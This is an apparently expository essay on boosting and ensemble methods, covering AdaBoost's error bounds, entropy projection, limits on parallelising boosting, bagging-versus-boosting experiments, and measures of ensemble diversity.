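The proof can ignore the rescaling, because only relative weights matter, and treat each update as multiplying the weights of missed examples by √((1 − ε)/ε) and dividing the others by the same number. Each round then multiplies the total weight by 2√(ε(1 − ε)), which is less than one whenever the hypothesis has an edge. The logarithm of √((1 − ε)/ε) is half the hypothesis's voting weight. If the final vote gets an example wrong, the hypotheses that missed it have at least half of the total voting weight, so the increases in that example's weight at least cancel the decreases, and it ends with at least its starting weight. The share of such examples therefore cannot exceed the total weight that remains.

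The bound can be loose. In the ten-example case it is 58% after three rounds, although the actual training error is zero. However, it falls exponentially if the edges stay above some fixed value γ. After about ln(m)/(2γ²) rounds it drops below 1/m, so the vote gets all m training examples right. With an edge of 0.1 and a thousand examples, 346 rounds are enough.

Freund and Schapire expected edges to shrink in practice as the weights move away from the original distribution, so requiring them to stay above some γ is a real restriction. AdaBoost doesn't need to know γ in advance, and a hypothesis with a larger edge lowers the bound more.

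The bound also does not directly cover new examples. For those, theorists use the margin, which is the share of voting weight on the right answer minus the share on the wrong one. *Optimal Parallelization of Boosting* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2024) explains that AdaBoost gives every training example a margin of order γ after about ln(m)/γ² rounds. With high probability, its error on new examples is then of order d · ln(m) · ln(m/d) / (γ²m), ignoring a term for the required confidence. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the weak learner's hypotheses.

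### The accuracy of independent voters

Freund and Schapire point out that if every hypothesis has edge γ, the AdaBoost bound matches the Chernoff bound on the probability that a coin with a ½ + γ chance of heads lands heads in fewer than half of T tosses. The match is even closer for boost-by-majority, an algorithm that Freund published between Schapire's construction and AdaBoost. It takes an unweighted vote and requires γ and the number of rounds T in advance.

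In the lecture notes *Boosting*, Hsu (2020) derives boost-by-majority as a strategy in a game. In each round, a booster chooses weights for the training examples, and a weak learner chooses a hypothesis with weighted accuracy of at least ½ + γ. The booster weights each example in proportion to the probability that the current vote on it will be decisive, calculated as if later votes were independent and each correct with probability ½ + γ. After T rounds, the training error of the final majority vote is at most the error rate of a majority vote over T independent voters with that accuracy. If each hypothesis has a weighted error of at most 30%, the training error is at most 21.6% after three rounds and at most 2.6% after 21.

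With three rounds, this rule reproduces Schapire's construction. Suppose the first hypothesis errs on 30% of examples. The second vote is decisive only if the first and third votes disagree. This has probability 0.3 on an example the first hypothesis got right, because the third must be wrong, and probability 0.7 on an example it got wrong, because the third must be right. The examples it got right therefore get a total weight proportional to 0.7 × 0.3, and the others get 0.3 × 0.7, so each group has half the total weight. The third vote is decisive only where the first two hypotheses disagree.

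Reweighting is also directly linked to the per-question success rate, p(x). Suppose that for every weighting of the training examples, some hypothesis in a finite set has an edge of at least γ. Hsu uses von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games to show that there is then one probability distribution over the set such that a hypothesis drawn from it is right with probability at least ½ + γ on every training example. This means p(x) is above one half for every x in the training data, as Condorcet's theorem requires. Voting over independent draws from this distribution would therefore work, but repeated runs on the original data draw from a different distribution, which may lack this property. Boosting finds suitable voters by changing the weights.

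In Kearns's example, almost every run on the original weights returns a rule that rejects the positive string 11110, which has weight 0.01, because the learner can stop once its rule accepts 0.51 of the positives. Suppose the first rule accepts only 10111. AdaBoost then lowers the weight of that string to exactly one half, so crossing off x2 alone is no longer enough and the second run must return a different rule. The weight of 11110 rises whenever a rule rejects it. In one plausible sequence, every rule after the first accepts two of the three more common strings, and the weight of 11110 after each of the first six rounds is 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 17% and 22%. If its weight reached one half, no rule that rejects it could have an edge. AdaBoost's bound on training error also applies when examples start with unequal weights, so once the bound falls below 0.01, the vote must accept all four strings.

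### The closest weights that cancel the last hypothesis

Many weightings give the last hypothesis an error of one half. In the ten-example case, one could put half the weight on example 1 and half on example 10. AdaBoost's choice has a simple justification, which Kivinen and Warmuth (1999), in *Boosting as Entropy Projection*, worked out. They measured the distance between new and old weights by relative entropy:

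relative entropy = Σ new weight · ln(new weight / old weight)

The sum runs over all training examples. It is zero if the weights don't change and positive otherwise, but it is not strictly a distance because swapping the old and new weights can change its value. The last hypothesis scores +1 on each example it got right and −1 on each one it got wrong. Kivinen and Warmuth proved that, when hypotheses give only yes-or-no answers, AdaBoost's new weights are the closest to the old ones, by this measure, that make the weighted sum of these scores zero. They describe such weights as uncorrelated with the hypothesis's mistakes. If hypotheses can also express confidence, AdaBoost finds these weights only approximately.

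Geometrically, the weightings that satisfy the condition form a flat surface, and the update projects the old weights onto it. Staying close to the old weights preserves the effect of earlier rounds and limits overreaction to noise, which matters when some labels are wrong.

In the first round of the worked example, the relative entropy between the new and old weights is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.7) = 0.087. The first factor in the training-error bound is 2√(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.917, and −ln 0.917 is also 0.087. Kivinen and Warmuth proved that the relative entropy always equals the negative log of the factor for this kind of update. The bound therefore falls more when the weights must change more to bring the last hypothesis's weighted error to 0.5.

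The condition applies only to the latest hypothesis. After the second round in the example, the second hypothesis has a weighted error of one half, but the first has one of 3 × 0.106 = 0.318. The first hypothesis has therefore regained an edge of 0.18, and a weak learner could legitimately return it again in the third round. The vote would then agree with the first hypothesis everywhere and miss examples 1 to 3, although the bound would still fall.

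Hypotheses do recur in this way over long runs. Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire (2004), in *The Dynamics of AdaBoost*, analysed cases in which the weights settle into a stable cycle. Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, proved that they don't always do so, answering a question open since 2012. Language models helped find the counterexample, which has 2,500 training examples and eight hypotheses. Its weights never settle into a finite cycle, even if the algorithm chooses the hypothesis with the largest edge in every round. With only eight hypotheses, AdaBoost must still return to earlier ones.

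### Cancelling every earlier hypothesis

One remedy, which Kivinen and Warmuth call the totally corrective algorithm, is to choose weights on which every earlier hypothesis has an error of one half. The algorithm again picks the closest weights in relative entropy, but with one condition for each past hypothesis. For any given sequence of hypotheses, its training-error bound is at least as good as the bound for correcting only the latest hypothesis. The comparison is somewhat artificial, since different weights would normally lead the weak learner to different hypotheses.

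Kivinen and Warmuth had reservations about the variant and presented it mainly as a theoretical comparison. With t past hypotheses, finding the weights is a numerical problem in t variables. One method is to cycle through the past hypotheses, applying an AdaBoost step to whichever has the largest edge or the largest deficit. They also suspected that total correction might sometimes overfit, so that the vote would match the training data closely but do worse on new examples. But they mentioned that other researchers had used a similar method successfully.

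There may also be no weights that satisfy all the conditions. With the ten examples, for instance, after two rounds examples 1 to 3 must have half the weight and examples 4 to 6 the other half, so examples 7 to 10 get none. The weak learner can then ignore those four. If its third hypothesis misses exactly those four, the next conditions require three separate groups to have half the weight each, which is impossible.

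For yes-or-no hypotheses, no weighting of the training examples can make every hypothesis so far right exactly half the time if and only if some weighted vote of those hypotheses, possibly with negative voting weights, gets every example right. One direction follows from the vote's combined score, which is positive on every example and so has a positive average under any weighting. If each hypothesis were right exactly half the time, that average would be zero. Failure to find the weights can therefore mean that the hypotheses already suffice for the training data.

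### What an edge does not guarantee

Even total correction restricts only the weights, not the errors of the next hypothesis. In the last row of the table for Schapire's construction, h2 errs only where h1 does, and the correlation between their errors on the original distribution is 0.72. In the first row they never err together, and the correlation is −0.56. Both rows satisfy all the requirements of the construction. The errors needn't be uncorrelated on the balanced distribution either, and they are only in the middle row.

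The edge does guarantee that h2 corrects some of h1's mistakes. Suppose h2 has an edge of γ on the balanced distribution. The examples that h1 gets right make up half the weight, so they contribute at most one half to h2's accuracy. The remaining γ must come from h1's mistakes, which make up the other half, so h2 must be right on at least a fraction 2γ of them. If h2's error is 30%, γ is 0.2 and h2 corrects at least 40% of h1's mistakes. If its error is 49%, it may correct as few as 2%.

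A hypothesis trained on reweighted data can also be worse than its predecessor on the original distribution, as in the first row of the table, where h2 errs on 42% of examples. Its error there can even exceed one half. Suppose h1 errs on 10% of examples, and h2 gets all of those right but misses 60% of the rest. Then h2 has an error of 30% on the balanced distribution and 54% on the original. Someone who selected voters by their individual accuracy would discard h2, although it is right on every example that h1 gets wrong.

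### Whether the rounds can run side by side

Karbasi and Larsen (2023) asked in *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting* whether a cleverer boosting algorithm could avoid training its voters one after another. In their model, the algorithm has p rounds and can call the weak learner up to t times per round. Every call can use a different weighting, but the weightings in a round can depend only on the training data and on hypotheses from earlier rounds. AdaBoost uses about ln(m)/γ² rounds with one call each, while bagging uses one round with many calls.

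Karbasi and Larsen proved that matching AdaBoost's accuracy in far fewer than ln(m)/γ rounds generally takes exponentially many calls. They also gave an algorithm that needs only one round, but the number of calls grows exponentially in d · ln(m)/γ². Their result left open whether a milder reduction, say from 1/γ² rounds towards 1/γ, might be cheap. Lyu, Wu and Yang (2024), in *The Cost of Parallelizing Boosting*, proved that it is not, since using fewer than about 1/γ² rounds already requires a number of calls exponential in d. Da Cunha and colleagues then found nearly matching upper and lower bounds. Apart from some extreme cases, the trade-off is

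p · ln(t) ≈ d · ln(m) / γ²

up to constant factors and smaller terms. Dividing the number of rounds by R therefore raises the number of calls per round to roughly e^(dR). The table shows how fast this grows for a thousand training examples, an edge of 0.1 and d = 10. It sets all the unknown constants to one, so only the pattern is meaningful.

| Rounds | Calls in each round |
|---|---|
| 691 (AdaBoost) | 1 |
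| 345 | about 500 million |
| 69 | about 10^43 |
| 1 | about 10^3000 |

The lower bounds come from a weak learner designed to reveal as little as possible. In the version by Lyu and colleagues, the weak learner tosses one coin per round for every possible question, and each coin is slightly biased toward the right answer. The outcomes form a hypothesis that is right on slightly more than half of all questions, so it has an edge on almost every weighting that is spread over many of them. The learner can return this hypothesis for nearly every call in the round. For weightings concentrated on a few questions, it can use one of a small stock of random hypotheses. A thousand calls in one round may therefore provide no more information about a typical question than a single coin toss, and finding the direction of a coin's bias takes about 1/γ² tosses. The calls are unlikely to include a weighting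 on which the hypothesis has no edge unless there are exponentially many of them.

The best parallel algorithms combine bagging and boosting. In each round, the algorithm of da Cunha and colleagues draws many random resamples from the current weights and runs the weak learner on all of them at once. It then performs R boosting steps without calling the weak learner again. After each step it searches the pool for a hypothesis that still has an edge on the updated weights, which requires only predictions and the known labels. The search succeeds if one of the resamples happens to look like a sample from the updated weights. The chance of that can be as low as about e^(−dR), so the pool needs around e^(dR) members. Random resampling can therefore produce the weightings that boosting would choose deliberately, but the pool must grow exponentially with the number of steps run without calling the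 weak learner.

The resamples must be random. Karbasi and Larsen discuss an earlier theorem by Long and Servedio, which covers algorithms that set each example's weight using only its label and the earlier hypotheses' predictions on it. These algorithms need about ln(m)/γ² rounds, no matter how many times they call the weak learner in each round. The theorem does not cover algorithms that resample at random.

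Copies run in parallel on the same data are more limited than the parallel calls in these theorems, which can each use a different weighting. The lower bounds show that even well-chosen weightings, combined by any method, cannot in general replace sequential rounds using a reasonable amount of computation.

However, the bounds describe the worst case. They assume only that the weak learner has an edge, and real learners are not designed to give the algorithm as little information as possible. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which mixtures of bagging and boosting worked well. The computation required also depends heavily on γ, so the theorems matter most for learners that are barely better than guessing.

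Knowing more about the problem can make the long sequence unnecessary. In *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes*, Prairie and Tan (2026) start from Freund's proof that a boosting algorithm that works for every problem needs about ln(1/ε)/γ² calls to reach an error of ε, where ε is now the final error. They note that the proof uses a highly artificial problem, a completely random function. For classes of functions with a certain closure property, their algorithm needs only about ln(1/ε) calls and a single batch of extra labelled examples.

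Prairie and Tan change the learner's task instead of reweighting the examples. The learner receives groups of k examples and predicts whether the number of positive ones is odd or even. A rule with 90% accuracy on single examples gets the parity of ten independent examples right only 55% of the time, because any odd number of mistakes flips the answer. A rule that predicts parity only slightly better than chance can therefore contain enough information to recover an accurate rule for single examples. To recover it, Prairie and Tan use a decoding method from the theory of error-correcting codes. The decoder produces a short list of candidate rules, at least one of which is accurate, and they use extra labelled examples to identify it.

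The closure property requires the parity function for a group to belong to the same class as the original function, so that the weak learner still has an edge on it. Many classes studied in theory have this property, but monotone functions do not, which is consistent with the result of Kearns and Valiant. If all inputs are equally likely and the learner has an edge on that distribution, one call to the learner is enough, but it must handle much longer inputs, with a group size of about ln(1/γ)/ε.

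## Bagging and boosting compared on the same learning tasks

The theorems on boosting cover idealised or worst-case learners, so only experiments can show how much reweighting improves on random resampling with ordinary learners. From the mid-1990s, several researchers ran both methods with the same learning algorithm on the same data.

### Results on ordinary data

Dietterich compared bagging and boosting on 33 classification tasks using C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees. Bagging combined 200 trees, and AdaBoost, the boosting method, combined at most 100. Boosting had a significantly lower error rate than bagging on eight tasks and a significantly higher one on one task, with no significant difference on the other 24. Compared with a single tree, boosting was significantly better on 17 tasks and bagging on 11, and neither was significantly worse on any. The size of the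 gap varied a great deal, as four of the tasks show.

| Task | Single tree | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition | 12.3% | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| Chess endgame | 18.9% | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| Sonar signals | 31.7% | 27.9% | 16.4% |
| Breast cancer (one of two data sets) | 26.6% | 26.9% | 31.8% |

Dietterich warned that the significance test used for most tasks produces too many false positives. But these should favour each method about equally, so they are unlikely to produce a score of eight to one.

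*Popular Ensemble Methods* (Opitz and Maclin, 1999) compared bagging and boosting on 23 tasks, using ensembles of 25 neural networks or 25 trees. With trees, AdaBoost had a lower error rate than bagging on 16 tasks and a higher one on six. With networks, its error rate was lower on 13 tasks and higher on nine. Boosted networks did worse than a single network on four tasks, including a heart disease task where the error rose from 18.6% to 21.1%. Bagged networks did worse than a single network on only one task, by 0.2 percentage points.

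Opitz and Maclin also built ensembles in which every network trained on the full data and only the random starting values differed. These ensembles were the closest in the experiments to independent copies, and they often did as well as bagging. On letter recognition, a single network misclassified 18.0% of cases, the randomly started ensemble 12.8%, the bagged one 10.5% and the boosted one 4.6%. Most methods got nearly all of their improvement from the first ten to fifteen voters, but boosted trees kept improving up to about 25.

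The studies agree, but their results are not fully independent, because they used many of the same data sets from one repository at the University of California, Irvine. Most of these are small tables of measurements, and one has only 57 cases. The learner was usually a decision tree, and every training example had a label.

How well boosting works seems to depend more on the data than on the learner. For each task, Opitz and Maclin divided the ensemble's error by the error of a single network or tree. Across tasks, the ratios for boosted networks and boosted trees had a correlation of 0.63, compared with −0.11 for bagging.

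### Wrong labels

The share of wrong labels in the data matters. Dietterich took nine tasks on which the ensemble methods had differed significantly and mislabeled a randomly chosen fraction of the cases. The table shows the number of significant differences.

| Wrong labels | Bagging beats boosting | Boosting beats bagging | Boosting beats a single tree | A single tree beats boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
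| 0% | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 5% | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10% | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 20% | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Wrong labels on 5% of the examples were enough to reverse the ranking of bagging and boosting. AdaBoost's weight update explains why. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and the first tree finds the true rule. The tree disagrees with the labels only on the mislabelled examples, so the update gives them half the total weight, and each one counts four times as much as a correctly labelled example. Under these weights the true rule does no better than guessing, and the next tree can do better only by fitting some of the wrong labels. Dietterich's measurements match this calculation. In a data set where 560 of 2,800 training examples had wrong labels, their share of the weight quickly settled at one half. Many of the resulting trees had error rates around 45%, little better than guessing.

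Wrong labels also violate the boosting theorems' assumption that the weak learner can beat chance on every weighting of the training cases. If two identical cases have opposite labels, no hypothesis beats chance when each carries half the weight. *Arcing Classifiers* (Breiman, 1998) pointed out that no weak learner exists when the classes overlap, as Breiman thought they did in virtually all real data. The theorems therefore cannot by themselves explain why boosting did well in these experiments.

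Bagging coped much better than boosting with mislabelled examples. Each resample leaves some of them out, so the trees are not all affected by the same errors. Dietterich suggested that this is why bagged trees became more diverse when labels were wrong, but did not test it.

Opitz and Maclin found the same pattern with neural networks when they added noise to both the labels and the input features. As the noise grew, bagging's advantage over a single network generally increased, while boosting's shrank or disappeared. They also built artificial data sets designed to make boosting perform poorly, with wrong labels on one side of a straight boundary. Adding ensemble members did not raise bagging's error on these data sets, but it sometimes raised boosting's.

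### Kappa-error diagrams

To see what the voters themselves were doing, Dietterich used a diagram that Margineantu and Dietterich (1997), in *Pruning Adaptive Boosting*, had introduced. It relies on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that measures how much two hypotheses agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The κ statistic measures how much two hypotheses agree beyond chance. Chance agreement is the rate at which they would agree if each gave every answer as often as it does now, but to examples chosen at random. Suppose two hypotheses each label 50 of 1,000 patients as sick, with ten patients in common. They agree on 920 patients, or 92%, but chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%, so κ is only (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16. Identical answers give a κ of 1, and a negative κ means less agreement than chance.

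A kappa-error diagram plots each pair of hypotheses in an ensemble, with their agreement (κ) on the horizontal axis and their average error rate on the vertical axis. Margineantu and Dietterich found that pairs of boosted trees formed a long diagonal cloud, from accurate pairs that agreed closely to inaccurate pairs that often disagreed. Pairs of bagged trees formed a tight cluster, because every tree trained on a sample from the same distribution.

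Part of the diagonal follows from arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, two hypotheses disagree only when exactly one is wrong, so two very accurate hypotheses must agree on almost every question. κ depends on accuracy even when errors are independent. If both answers are equally common, two such hypotheses have a κ of 0.64 when each is wrong on 10% of questions, and 0.16 when each is wrong on 30%. A low κ may therefore mean only that the hypotheses are poor. Dietterich's results include such cases. On a task about DNA sequences, boosted trees were the most diverse, but trees with randomised branching rules gave a more accurate vote. When 20% of the labels were wrong, boosted trees had κ values near zero and boosting came last.

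Webb and Zheng, in *Multi-Strategy Ensemble Learning*, studied the trade-off between accuracy and diversity on 41 data sets. They compared AdaBoost with wagging, a variant of bagging that keeps every example but gives each a random weight, and used 100 C4.5 trees in each ensemble. They measured diversity as the chance that two votes on the same question, drawn at random in proportion to their voting weights, will differ.

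| Average over 41 data sets | Wagging | AdaBoost | MultiBoosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 16.6% | 34.0% | 30.4% |
| Error of individual voters | 20.1% | 29.1% | 26.6% |
| Error of the vote | 16.0% | 15.3% | 15.1% |

A single ordinary tree misclassified 18.6% of cases. The individual boosted trees were much less accurate, but their vote was slightly more accurate than the wagged trees' vote and had the lower error on 27 of the 41 data sets. Voting reduced error by 13.8 percentage points for the boosted trees and 4.1 for the wagged trees, but most of that difference offset the boosted trees' lower individual accuracy.

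Greater diversity did not always make up for less accurate voters. When Webb and Zheng increased the number of boosted trees from ten to 100, diversity rose from 27.6% to 34.0%, but the error of individual voters also rose, from 26.0% to 29.1%. MultiBoosting restarts the process with new random weights after every ten trees. Its voters were less diverse than AdaBoost's but more accurate, and its vote had a lower error on 25 data sets and a higher one on ten.

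Margineantu and Dietterich developed their diagram while studying how many boosted trees an ensemble needs. On ten data sets, they compared several ways of choosing which trees to keep. Keeping only the earliest trees worked badly, so some later ones must have been more useful to the vote. Choosing trees whose training weights differed most, as measured by relative entropy, also worked badly. Choosing the pairs with the lowest κ worked about as well as searching for the subset whose vote did best on held-out data, and both worked well. Giving different answers was thus a better sign that a tree would be useful than training on very different weights. The held-out search could discard a large share of the trees with little loss of accuracy on five of the data sets, but heavy pruning reduced accuracy substantially on the other five.

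### Which errors each method removes

The usual explanation for these results splits errors into bias and variance. Breiman's version, which is closely related to the per-question success rate, p(x), defines both terms using many trees, each trained on a fresh data set. Variance is the avoidable error on inputs where the trees' most common answer is the best one available, and bias is the avoidable error on all other inputs. A large vote over these trees would remove the variance but leave the bias, or even increase it. Bagging only approximates this vote because it trains its trees on resamples of one data set.

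Breiman estimated bias and variance on four artificial problems where the best possible answers were known. Single trees had a bias of at most 1.7 percentage points and a variance of 14 to 21 points. On one problem, bagging reduced the variance from 19.6 to 5.0 points and AdaBoost reduced it to 1.3, although AdaBoost also raised the bias from 0.1 to 1.2. Boosting reduced variance more than bagging did on all four problems. This is unexpected if boosting mainly helps on questions that most runs get wrong, because these problems had very few such questions.

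On natural data sets, Webb and Zheng found a different pattern using a slightly different definition. Boosting reduced average bias from 12.3 to 10.8 points, while wagging reduced it only to 12.0. Wagging reduced variance more, from 6.4 to 4.0 points, compared with 4.6 for boosting. Opitz and Maclin report that Bauer and Kohavi also found that boosting reduces bias on some real tasks. Bagging sometimes did so too, and boosting's error tended to rise on the tasks where it increased variance. Bias is hard to estimate on real data because nobody knows the best possible answers and researchers must hold back much of the data to make the estimate. Still, these results suggest that boosting can correct some errors that a vote over independent copies would not.

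### Whether the weighting formula matters

Breiman suspected that AdaBoost worked because it concentrated on difficult examples, and that its exact formula was unimportant. Breiman called the general approach "arcing", for adaptive resampling and combining, and tested this idea with an improvised rule called arc-x4. The rule draws each example for the next training set with probability proportional to 1 + m⁴, where m is the number of earlier hypotheses that misclassified it. An example misclassified three times is therefore 82 times as likely to be drawn as one never misclassified. All hypotheses have equal weight in the final vote. Breiman chose the fourth power after trying the first, second and fourth on one artificial data set.

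AdaBoost and arc-x4 performed about equally well. Over eleven data sets, AdaBoost had the lower error on six and arc-x4 on five. AdaBoost beat bagging on ten of the data sets, and arc-x4 beat it on nine. On handwritten digits, the error rate was 27.1% for a single tree, 10.5% for bagging, 7.5% for arc-x4 and 6.2% for AdaBoost.

Webb and Zheng raise an objection based on Bauer and Kohavi's experiments. A boosting program can either draw a random sample according to the weights or pass the weights directly to the learner. AdaBoost works equally well both ways, but arc-x4 does much worse without the random sampling. Breiman's results for AdaBoost agree, since removing the randomness lowered its error on six data sets and raised it on five. The exact formula therefore seems to matter little as long as random sampling adds variation, but AdaBoost also works well without it.

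AdaBoost's speed in eliminating training errors does not explain its accuracy on new cases. In Breiman's experiments, AdaBoost's vote usually got every training example right after three to five trees. On letter recognition, stopping there gave a test error of 7.9%, worse than bagging's 6.4%, but continuing to 50 trees reduced AdaBoost's error to 3.4%.

Neither method helped linear discriminant analysis, a learner that fits a simple model and changes little when its data change. On a heart disease task, its error was 25.8% alone, 25.8% with bagging and 26.6% with boosting. Boosting gives more weight to misclassified cases, which helps only if the learner can then classify them correctly, and linear discriminant analysis tended to misclassify the same cases again. Its weighted error then exceeded one half, and Breiman had to reset the weights about once every five to nine rounds, depending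 on the data set.

### Training for disagreement

Some methods aim for disagreement itself. Liu and Yao (1999), in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation*, trained all the neural networks in an ensemble at once and penalised them for making similar errors. In a simplified form, each network minimises

(f − y)² − λ(f − f̄)²

f is the network's output, y is the right answer and f̄ is the average output of the ensemble. The constant λ controls how strongly the formula rewards a network for differing from the average. Suppose the right answer is 10, the average is 12 and λ is 0.5. If we treat the average as fixed, the best output for a network is 8, because its error then offsets those of the others. When λ is zero, the networks learn independently.

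Minku and Yao report that negative correlation learning has outperformed both bagging and boosting when all the training data are available at the start. Yao helped develop the method, so comparisons by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

Melville and Mooney (2004), in *Creating Diversity In Ensembles Using Artificial Data*, developed DECORATE, which works with any learner that fits its training data well. It trains the first hypothesis on the real data. Before each later round, it generates artificial examples with roughly the same range of features and gives them labels that tend to contradict the current ensemble's predictions. If the ensemble assigns one label a probability of 80% and the other 20%, the artificial example gets the first label with 20% probability and the second with 80%. The next hypothesis trains on the real and artificial examples together, and DECORATE keeps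 it only if the ensemble's error on the real training data doesn't increase.

Melville and Mooney tested DECORATE on 15 data sets with 15 trees per ensemble, varying how much of the training data the methods used. The table shows the number of data sets on which DECORATE was significantly better or worse.

| Training data used | Against bagging | Against AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 better, 0 worse | 7 better, 1 worse |
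| 10% | 9 better, 1 worse | 10 better, 2 worse |
| 40% | 6 better, 2 worse | 5 better, 5 worse |
| 100% | 4 better, 2 worse | 3 better, 6 worse |

DECORATE's advantage was largest when data were scarce. Bagging and boosting can only reuse the examples they have, which limits how different their hypotheses can be, while DECORATE can generate as many artificial examples as it needs. With plenty of data, AdaBoost had a small advantage on these tasks. In a larger test on 33 full data sets, DECORATE and AdaBoost were each significantly better on four, and the other 25 showed no significant difference.

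Melville and Mooney also varied the number of invented examples to test whether more diverse ensembles were more accurate. Diversity correlated at 0.66 with the gap between the average tree's error and the vote's error, but at only 0.16 with the vote's improvement over a single tree trained normally. Much of the benefit of greater diversity only offset the extra errors that the invented examples caused.

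## What ensemble diversity is and whether measuring it helps

Melville and Mooney's correlations depend on how they measured diversity, and researchers have proposed dozens of other measures. Researchers agree on a definition only for ensembles that average numerical predictions and are evaluated by squared error, as Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*.

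### Averaging numbers

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and the three members of an ensemble predict 8, 11 and 14. Their average is 11, so the ensemble's squared error is 1. The members' own squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. The difference of 6 equals the average squared distance of the three predictions from their mean, (9 + 0 + 9)/3. This spread is called the ambiguity, and Krogh and Vedelsby proved in 1994 that it always equals the difference between the members' average squared error and the ensemble's squared error.

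For the proof, let f be a member's prediction, f̄ the ensemble's average and y the right answer. Each member's error f − y is the sum of f − f̄ and f̄ − y. If we square this sum and average over the members, the cross term disappears because the differences f − f̄ average zero. Rearranging what remains gives the ambiguity decomposition:

(f̄ − y)² = average of (f − y)² − average of (f − f̄)²

The ambiguity doesn't depend on the right answer. It is also never negative, so the ensemble's squared error is never greater than its members' average squared error. But raising the ambiguity doesn't necessarily help. If the predictions change to 5, 11 and 17, the ambiguity rises from 6 to 24, but the members' average error rises from 7 to 25, and the ensemble's error is still 1. Liu and Yao's negative correlation learning uses this same ambiguity term to reward networks for differing. When λ, the weight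 on that reward, is one, their formula averaged over the networks equals the ensemble's squared error.

Ueda and Nakano (1996) extended the analysis to the error that an ensemble of m members can expect over all the training sets it might have received:

expected error = bias + variance/m + (1 − 1/m) · covariance

Here the bias is the squared distance between the right answer and the ensemble's average prediction over training sets. The variance is averaged over members and the covariance over pairs of members. Suppose the bias is 1 and each member's variance is 9. Three members with zero covariance have an expected error of 1 + 3 = 4. A covariance of 3 raises it to 6, and a covariance of −3 lowers it to 2. Even the most favourable covariance can't reduce the error below the bias of 1. Independent calls to a language model have zero covariance on any single question, so averaging many of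 them removes the variance and leaves the bias. That is why averaging thirty answers helped so little in Fortuna and Bertalanič's measurements.

Wood and colleagues rearranged the terms so that diversity appears on its own:

expected error = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

Diversity is now the expected ambiguity, and the noise is the error that no predictor could avoid. The same form provably holds for several other ways of scoring errors, if the ensemble combines its predictions in the way that matches the score. The matching combination is the ordinary average for squared error, and a rescaled geometric mean of the members' probabilities for cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability on the right answer.

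When Wood and colleagues enlarged an ensemble of bagged trees that predicted house prices, bias and variance stayed constant and the whole improvement came from diversity. But on handwritten digits, ensembles of larger neural networks were more accurate than ensembles of small ones despite being less diverse, because the larger networks had much lower bias and variance. Wood and colleagues therefore argue for trading diversity off against bias and variance rather than maximising it.

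The analysis also distinguishes copies, which differ only by chance, from members that differ systematically. Suppose the right answer is 10. If every member predicts 12 on average over training sets, averaging the members cannot remove the squared bias of 4. If half the members predict 12 on average and the other half 8, each still has a squared bias of 4, but the ensemble has none. Bagging produces copies. Boosting can produce members that differ systematically, because it trains each one on a different weighting of the data.

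### Good and bad disagreement in a vote

Suppose three voters answer a yes-or-no question with yes, yes and no. If the right answer is yes, the majority is right, and combining the votes lowers the error from the average voter's one third to zero. If the right answer is no, the majority is wrong, and combining the votes raises the error from two thirds to one. Whether the same disagreement helps or hurts therefore depends on the right answer. Wood and colleagues proved that when each answer counts simply as right or wrong, the benefit of an ensemble over its average member always depends on the right answer, whatever rule is used to combine the answers.

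Gavin Brown and Ludmila Kuncheva dealt with this by splitting diversity in two. For each question, take the share of votes that dissent from the majority. "Good" diversity is the average of this share over all questions, counting it as zero where the majority is wrong. "Bad" diversity counts it as zero where the majority is right. For yes-or-no questions,

vote error = average voter's error − good diversity + bad diversity

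When the majority is right, the dissenting votes are the wrong ones, so subtracting their share from the share of wrong votes leaves an error of zero. When the majority is wrong, the dissenting votes are the right ones, so adding their share to the share of wrong votes gives an error of one. The table applies the formula to three voters who each err on 30% of questions.

| How the errors overlap | Good diversity | Bad diversity | Vote error |
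|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| They are independent | 14.7% | 6.3% | 21.6% |
| They are identical | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| They always come in pairs | 0% | 15% | 45% |

Voters whose errors come in pairs are more diverse than identical voters, but their vote is worse.

Breiman took a different approach in later work on random forests, which are bagged decision trees that also pick each branching question from a random subset of the features. Breiman bounded the error of a large forest using the strength of its trees, s, and the correlation between them, ρ. For yes-or-no questions s is 2p̄ − 1, where p̄ is the average accuracy of a tree, and the bound is

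vote error ≤ ρ(1 − s²) / s²

In a large vote, the margin on question x is p(x) − (1 − p(x)), or 2p(x) − 1. Its average over questions is s. Its variance is 4 · Var(p(x)), which equals ρ(1 − s²) when the voters are independent copies. The vote can be wrong only if the margin is zero or less, and so at least s below its average. Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often a quantity is far from its average, limits this to at most a fraction ρ(1 − s²)/s² of questions.

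The bound correctly implies that voters can be less accurate if their errors are less correlated, but it is very loose. The model that is right 90% of the time on most questions and 20% of the time on the rest has a ρ of 0.43. A large vote over its copies is wrong on 20% of questions, but the bound is 116%. For the model with p(x) of 0.6 on half the questions and 0.92 on the other half, the bound is 38%, but the actual error approaches zero as the vote grows. No formula that uses only average accuracy and correlation can give the exact error.

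### Four measures from one table

Most measures of diversity in voting start from a table that divides the questions according to which of two voters is right:

| | Second voter right | Second voter wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First voter right | a | b |
| First voter wrong | c | d |

If the four entries are shares that add up to one, four common measures are

disagreement = b + c

double fault = d

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

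ρ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Higher disagreement means more diversity, as do lower values of the other three measures. For ensembles of more than two voters, researchers usually average each measure over all pairs. Q and ρ have the same sign, and both are zero if the two voters err independently. Q is always at least as far from zero as ρ, and it reaches 1 whenever one voter also makes all of the other's errors. If one voter errs on 10% of questions and the other errs on those and a further 20%, Q is 1 but ρ is only 0.51.

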